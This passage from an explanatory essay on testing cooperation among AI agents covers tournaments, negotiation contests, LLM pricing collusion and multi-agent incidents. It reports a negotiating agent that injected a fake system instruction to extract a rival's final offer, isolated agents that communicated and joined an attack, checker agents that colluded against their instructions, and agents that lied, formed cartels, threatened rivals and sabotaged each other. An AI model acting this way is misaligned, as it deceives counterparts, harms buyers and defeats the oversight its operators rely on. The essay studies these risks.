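The unconditional cooperator has the best average because it keeps cooperating after the suspicious agent's first defection. Tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two agents then take turns defecting. The ranking reverses against the constant defector. The unconditional cooperator gets nothing, so its exploitability is 1, compared with 0.1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for the suspicious agent.

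Adding a few defectors to the test partners would not reveal the problem either, because the unconditional cooperator still averages more than tit-for-tat until about one partner in five always defects. If owners switch to the unconditional cooperator because of its high average, a developer who releases a defector can expect it to earn 4 points a round from every copy it meets. A test report should therefore give the worst result alongside the average.

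### Melting Pot and Concordia

Melting Pot, the suite from which most SocialJax worlds derive, made testing agents with unfamiliar partners a standard procedure. Each test puts the agents being evaluated, called the focal population, in a simulated world with a background population of agents that the suite's designers trained in advance. The focal agents do not encounter these background agents during training. In some tests the focal agents are the majority, and in others they are the minority. The score is the focal agents' average return.

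*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives results for several learning methods. The returns below are for one of them, V-MPO, in the open version of Harvest, where overeating stops the apples from growing back.

| Agents | With their training partners | With a first group of strangers | With a second group of strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on their own rewards** | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
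| **Trained on a shared reward** | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| **Moving at random** | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

With familiar partners, agents trained on a shared reward earned four times the return of selfish agents. They lost most of that advantage with the first group of unfamiliar partners, and did worse than the selfish agents with the second. Self-play testing alone would not have revealed this. Agents that moved at random also beat the selfish agents in self-play, probably because they ate too slowly to ruin the orchard.

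The random agents are also a useful check in Melting Pot's versions of Overcooked. In one kitchen, all six kinds of trained agent scored 0 in self-play but between 162 and 253 with one group of strangers. An agent moving at random scored 248 with the same strangers, so the strangers were evidently doing the cooking, and the trained agents' high scores are not evidence of good teamwork.

Researchers who use Melting Pot's environments don't always test their agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) describes agents trained and tested only in the original games, because the researchers were interested in cooperative performance rather than in new partners. That is a legitimate choice, but readers need to check whether a study tested agents with unfamiliar partners before treating its Melting Pot results as evidence about them.

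A contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 exposed another weakness. Its scores measured progress over earlier agents, which may not have cooperated well themselves. To compare entries across worlds, the organisers rescaled each score against a range of earlier results. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a score above 1 means the entry beat the best earlier agent, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst. For example, if the earlier agents' returns ranged from 10 to 25, a return of 20 would become (20 − 10)/(25 − 10), or about 0.67.

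*Beyond the high score* labels each test with the cooperative abilities it requires and uses the scores to estimate which abilities each entry had. The top entries were more likely to score well on tests that did not require cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better cooperators. The winning team reportedly used hard-coded rules tailored to particular worlds. Including unfamiliar partners is therefore not enough to make a good test if an entry can score well without dealing with them.

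The following year's contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, was for language-model agents. It used Concordia, a simulator in which agents say what they want to do in ordinary language and another language model works out what happens. After entrants had developed their agents, the agents faced new situations and partners without any practice. The situations ranged from haggling to collective action, and an agent did well by finding gains that it could share with others. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) found that the agents fell well short of what reliable cooperation would require, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The weakness in enforcing norms is worrying because most of the repeated-game strategies that sustain cooperation depend on players that punish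 defection. However, the contest tested models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

### A tournament for negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025, published in *PNAS* in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues modelled a much larger contest on Axelrod's tournaments. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for language-model agents rather than training models. The researchers analysed 180,098 negotiations between these agents.

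Entrants practised by having their agents haggle over a used lamp. The organisers then tested the agents on haggling over a table, a scenario the entrants had not seen in advance. In the final round, agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. Each contract covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario.

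GPT-4.5 gave each set of instructions separate ratings from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being assertive about one's own interests). Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents earned more for themselves, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. Their advantage came from reaching deals more often. In the contract negotiations that ended in agreement, warmer agents earned fewer points, while dominant agents earned more.

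Both results can hold, as a hypothetical example shows. A warm agent that reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 50 points per deal averages 45 points per negotiation. A tougher agent that reaches a deal only 60% of the time but earns 65 points per deal averages 39.

Vaccaro and colleagues see support here for Axelrod's finding that nice strategies succeed, but the parallel is loose. Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, whereas warmth is largely a matter of tone, and a warm agent can still take most of the value. A press release distributed by GlobeNewswire (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport and then use everything it had learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on all the main measures except speed, for which the release gives no result. The tournament is better evidence for keeping the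 other side talking than for being generous. Participants also chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, worked by deception. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list its planned offers, including its final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. It was among the best agents at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. Low satisfaction would matter more in a repeated game, where a cheated partner could refuse to deal again, than in this tournament, where every negotiation was a single encounter.

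How well a tough approach works probably depends on how much a negotiator loses when an offer fails. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but still gained the most. Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organisers, suggests another exception in an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. He expects warmth to matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness.

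### People as partners

Ben might also book his own table, and Ada's assistant would then be playing against a person. Crandall and colleagues (2018) reported an early success with human partners in *Cooperating with machines*. They gave a reinforcement-learning algorithm the ability to send simple messages and tested it in a variety of repeated two-player games. The algorithm cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. The messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm.

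People may behave differently when they know their partner is a machine. In a later experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, bots were better than people at getting human players to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when players learned they were facing a bot.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people expected artificial partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but were less willing to cooperate in return. This suggests that they were motivated more by greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperative partner) than by fear (distrust of the partner). If so, making an assistant more trustworthy would do little to increase people's cooperation with it, and making it unconditionally kind would invite exploitation.

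The gap varies by country. People in the United States have cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while people in Japan have treated both alike. People also reciprocate more when they know that a human receives the machine's payoff, so Ada's assistant might get better treatment from Ben by making clear that Ada will miss dinner. But owners also have a reason to hide that they are using an assistant. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people show less trust and cooperation when they know an AI makes decisions for their partner, but behave normally when they are unsure whether one is involved.

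Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, used simulations to test whether cooperative machines could make the people around them more cooperative. Simulated players evolved over thousands of generations in groups that included some artificial agents. In a group of *k* + 1 players whose shared pool is multiplied by *r*, each unit contributed returns *r*/(*k* + 1) to its contributor, who therefore gets the full unit back only if *r* is at least *k* + 1.

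Agents programmed to always contribute increase everyone's payoff, including that of players who keep their unit, so they don't change this threshold. In the simulations, these agents raised overall cooperation only through their own contributions. Players who could control the agents evolved to make them contribute, but often kept their own units. The agents covered their own contributions, so players lost nothing by making them contribute.

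Agents that copied the player they were facing did change its incentives. If each of the other *k* places holds such an agent with probability ρ, a player's contribution brings another ρ*k* contributions with it on average. Contributing then pays if

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(1 + ρ*k*).

In the earlier public goods game with three players and a factor of 1.5, this means that at least half of a player's partners must be copying agents. If all of them are, contributing is worthwhile whenever *r* is at least 1, so the dilemma disappears.

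The copying agents in this model know a player's exact tendency to cooperate and match it within the same game. Real agents would have to rely on past behaviour, which may be hard to observe. The players are also simulated, and the result depends on how they adapt. In other simulations, based on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, agents that helped everyone sometimes promoted more cooperation than agents that helped only cooperators. The arithmetic explains why a self-interested player has no reason to contribute when agents cooperate unconditionally, but it can't be used to predict how people would respond to such agents.

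Bots may also be able to help people cooperate with each other. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* reports an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game and could change whom they were connected to. In some networks, bots using only local information intervened in these choices. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, and the method worked better than adding bots that played tit-for-tat. One likely reason is that breaking a connection affects only the two players it joined, while tit-for-tat in a group punishes cooperators along with defectors.

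## Judging what a result means for deployed systems

Suppose five companies each have an agent that uses the same online service, such as a database. An agent can send requests at the normal rate or at double that rate. An agent that doubles its rate gets more of its own work done but slows the service for everyone. If *k* agents double their rate, an agent at the normal rate earns 10 − 2*k* points a day and an agent at the double rate earns 13 − 2*k*.

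| Agents at the double rate (*k*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff at the normal rate** | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | – |
| **Payoff at the double rate** | – | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

If two others have doubled, an agent earns 6 by staying at the normal rate. If it doubles too, it raises *k* to 3 and earns 7. Doubling gains it 1 point no matter how many others have doubled, so doubling is the dominant action. All five agents therefore double and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 10 if none had doubled.

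Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar result with real language models. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

The database operator could make the normal rate dominant by charging more than 1 point a day for the double rate. With a fee of 2 points, for example, an agent earns 10 − 2*j* at the normal rate and 9 − 2*j* at the double rate, where *j* is the number of other agents using the double rate.

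Without a fee, the agents could rely on permanent retaliation. A lone defector earns 11 on the first day instead of 10, and 3 a day once the others double too. Cooperation therefore needs

δ ≥ (11 − 10)/(11 − 3) = 1/8.

Even a game that lasts 1.14 rounds on average meets this condition. But the formula assumes that the same five agents keep meeting and that each sees at once when another doubles. If the others need *n* days to notice, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/8, so a ten-day delay requires δ of at least 0.81. If the agents can see only that the service is slow, a faulty server could set off retaliation in which each of them loses 7 points a day. The assumption of fixed partners also matters, since Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation language models achieve through repetition drops sharply when partners vary.

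### The same table as a cartel

Now suppose the five agents set prices for competing sellers. The normal rate now stands for a high price and the double rate for a price cut. A seller that cuts its price gains 1 point, and each of the other four loses 2. If all five keep their prices high, each earns 10, and if all five cut them, each earns 3.

The payoffs have not changed, but the agents now gain at the buyers' expense. High prices raise the sellers' combined profit from 15 to 50, and buyers lose at least those 35 points, since some will also go without the product. The fee becomes a penalty that a cartel imposes on members who cut prices, and permanent retaliation becomes the threat of a price war. A researcher who reports only the agents' payoffs would record the same improvement in both stories.

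Definitions of collusion differ on whether it has to be secret. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines it as secretive cooperation that harms another party. Sellers that openly copy each other's high prices would not be colluding under that definition, although their buyers would pay just as much as if the sellers had coordinated in secret. Harm to outsiders matters more than secrecy when judging a result.

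### Evidence on pricing algorithms

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple Q-learning agents can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium price when sellers meet only once. The agents did so without communicating, much as the Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma learned to cooperate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result held when costs, demand or the number of firms varied. It also cites field evidence from Assad and colleagues (2024) that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them.

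Q-learners were imperfect colluders because, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out, they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models largely avoid these problems, and Fish and colleagues (2025) found that they can also sustain high prices.

Keppo and colleagues tested how easily such arrangements break down. Their sellers ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and received data on their own prices, sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The researchers made a seller patient or short-sighted by prompting it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

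| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the Q-learner kept learning |
| One patient large model, one patient smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
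| Five patient | 3% |

The first three rows fit the theory of repeated games, but one impatient seller does not necessarily break up a cartel. If one of our five sellers always cuts its price, the other four still earn 8 each by keeping theirs high, and the δ they need rises only from 1/8 to 1/6. A difference in model size did not help buyers either, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

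The result in the last row, which suggests that a market with five sellers is fairly safe, may not extend to other models. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and had each maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. All the agents had the same wholesale cost, which made a common price easier to find.

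How a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as which model it chooses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every buyer. Language models that saw the full list of past prices and posted a new price each period kept prices high when competing with each other. Models that saw summaries and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods drove prices down. They conclude that an auditor has to examine more than the prompt and the underlying model.

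Some economists think crude pricing algorithms pose more danger than clever ones. PYMNTS's *Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion?*, a review of this research, argues that high prices often result from limitations in an algorithm's design and that more sophisticated algorithms often compete harder. One of Bichler and colleagues' results fits this view. Most of the standard learning algorithms they tested ended up near the competitive price, but two copies of a simple one called UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed. The language-model results are harder to explain this way, since Keppo and colleagues' patient sellers wrote that they wanted to avoid destructive price wars. High prices seem to come both from design limitations and from sellers avoiding price wars, and a better algorithm would fix only the design limitations.

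Sellers may also buy their agents from the same developer. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that rely on one pre-trained model with some bias towards recommending high prices. If the model's answers vary enough, prices become competitive in the long run. Configuring the model to answer consistently, as companies usually want, can push the market past a threshold into collusion.

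So far, courts have dealt mainly with shared software. On 29 July 2026, a US appeals court found it plausible that Atlantic City casino hotels had broken antitrust law by feeding private data into the same pricing program, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026). The hotels allegedly followed the program's suggestions about 90% of the time. Courts have been less receptive to claims that involve only public information, according to PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*. Buyers could therefore find it harder to challenge agents that match prices from a public list, as Anthropic's agents did.

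### Agents that cooperate against their instructions

Cooperation between agents can also harm the people who deployed them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated with agents in other test runs. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Stanford and Georgia Tech researchers in which pairs of agents assigned to check each other's work jointly broke their instructions in 94% of test sequences,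 but not when the researchers erased their memories.

*PROVE* (2026) likens the first of these cases to the last because in both, the agents worked together against a check on their own work. A developer that uses one agent to check another needs the checker to refuse some kinds of cooperation, and training for teamwork may weaken that refusal. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents. A higher cooperation score could therefore indicate that an agent is better suited to working in a team but less suited to checking other agents.

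### Can games predict how deployed agents behave?

Payoff tables may reveal little about systems as complicated as these. Kumar and colleagues tested part of this concern in April 2026. After their 41 open models had played six games, they put the same models in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. They ran 17,388 of these projects and scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how scores differed for a model one standard deviation higher on each behaviour, after adjusting for the other games and general ability.

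| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking more from a pool that all teams need for production** | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| **Making more effort when the least effort sets everyone's payoff** | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| **Taking more from a common resource** | −0.07 | +0.65 | no clear difference |
| **Taking more from it when players can fine each other** | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

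Only the first behaviour goes with worse reports on all three measures. The others have mixed associations, so no general cooperation score would have predicted good teamwork. The large, opposite numbers for quality in the last two rows may be unreliable because the two games are nearly the same. Models that take a lot in one probably do so in the other, which makes the games' separate effects hard to estimate.

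Kumar and colleagues don't claim that the association they found is causal. Their margins of error are probably too narrow, because thousands of reports came from only 41 models and the main equation has no term for other differences between those models. One prompt that made models more cooperative in the games improved only the completeness of their reports. Still, the games could be useful for a first screening, since all six took about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for one team project.

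The agents in each team also had a common goal, unlike the five companies' agents. Affonso notes that researchers still need to test whether behaviour in games carries over to natural-language dealings with real economic stakes. Such tests are possible. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, 69 employees each had an agent that traded their real belongings with the other agents, according to a blog post by dgallitelli.

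Deployed agents have several features that the games leave out, one of which is that nobody knows their payoffs. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes how some agents in the July incident risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others had repeatedly urged one of them to do so. A game in which every agent values only its own task would not have predicted this. The sociologist Or Rubin suggests three possible reasons: training to be agreeable, examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, and training that rewards a group's success.

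Deployed agents may also act alike because they share a model. Anthropic reports that when 30 copies of a model started a programming project at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time. If the five agents using the database are copies, they may all hold back or all double, and a small change to their shared model could cut each agent's score from 10 points to 3.

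Real agents also have more options than players in a simple game, and they have human owners they can ask. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. A payoff table might have listed only two actions, continuing and giving way, but the agents also sabotaged each other's work and locked each other out. Some called a truce and asked a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

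These differences are good reasons not to treat a game as a forecast, but a game can still identify a cause. Keppo and colleagues could make one seller short-sighted and leave everything else unchanged, which is rarely possible with field data. The drop from 22% to 10% is evidence that a difference in patience can weaken collusion, though the figures themselves don't predict what would happen in any real market. A competition authority could look for that difference when two companies want to merge. Similarly, the database operator shouldn't expect a fee of exactly 2 to work, but it can learn that careful, capable agents will flood a service if extra requests are free.

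Even a cause found in one game may not have the same effect elsewhere. Adding sellers lowered prices in one experiment but did not prevent price matching in another, and larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Sceptics are right to doubt numbers taken from a single game, but their objection is much weaker when the same cause has the same effect across several games and models, and deployed agents face the incentive behind it.

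### Cooperative skills that also serve threats

An agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. Suppose the database operator charges its fee of 2, so all five agents stay at the normal rate and earn 10. One of them threatens to double its rate unless each of the other four gives it 1 point a day. Carrying out the threat would reduce its payoff from 10 to 9, so the others can ignore it.

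But if the agent can bind itself to carry out the threat, each of the others loses 2 points by refusing and only 1 by giving in. If they all give in, the agent earns 14 and the others earn 9 each. Persuasion has the same two uses, because an agent that can talk the others into restraint may also be able to talk them into giving in.

Training can produce such behaviour even when it is meant to be defensive. Anderson describes how Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and, separately, to run a business. In a simulated contest between vending businesses, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

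One answer is to limit what agents can commit to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists this as a research direction, along with keeping people involved in decisions. The database operator could cap the request rate, which would make the threatened action impossible. It could also enforce only contracts that everyone affected has signed. If it required only the agents' signatures, it would still enforce a cartel's contract, because the buyers would not have to sign.

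Potential victims can also use commitment to protect themselves. If the four agents are bound never to pay, the fifth agent loses 1 point from the threat and gains nothing. This defense works only if they commit first and the fifth agent knows they have, so it could make the race to commit worse.

Researchers might also reply that general models will learn to persuade and threaten anyway, but that a willingness to settle conflicts needs deliberate work. Anthropic's programming experiment partly supports this, because the most capable models in it often locked the others out before making peace. The reply is less convincing for methods designed to steer other agents, such as the one that left a learning partner with 0.10 points a round. Developers should test such methods for extortion before releasing them.

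### Questions to ask of a claimed result

- **Who is outside the game?** The report should count what buyers, bystanders and the agents' own supervisors gain or lose. Agents can also enforce a bad rule. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) points out that the sanctions that sustain cooperation can also uphold harmful norms.
- **Did the agents act, or only talk?** *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion, separates discussing a collusive plan from carrying it out. A promise to use the database at the normal rate needs the same check.
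- **What would defection have gained?** If doubling the rate brought no advantage in the experiment, restraint is not evidence of cooperation.
- **What could the agents see?** A result that depends on everyone knowing who doubled may fail when agents see only a slow service.
- **Who were the partners?** The result may differ for copies, training partners, unfamiliar agents and groups whose members change.
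- **How much evidence is independent?** Thousands of moves may come from a handful of games, and thousands of games from a few models.
- **What happens if an owner opts out?** A method that works only while all five companies use it needs somebody to stop the first one from leaving.
- **What else did the method teach?** Researchers can put the trained agent in a market, in the role of a checker, and in a game where threats pay.
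- **Is the claim about a direction or an amount?** An experiment may show that fees reduce flooding without showing what fee a real service should charge.
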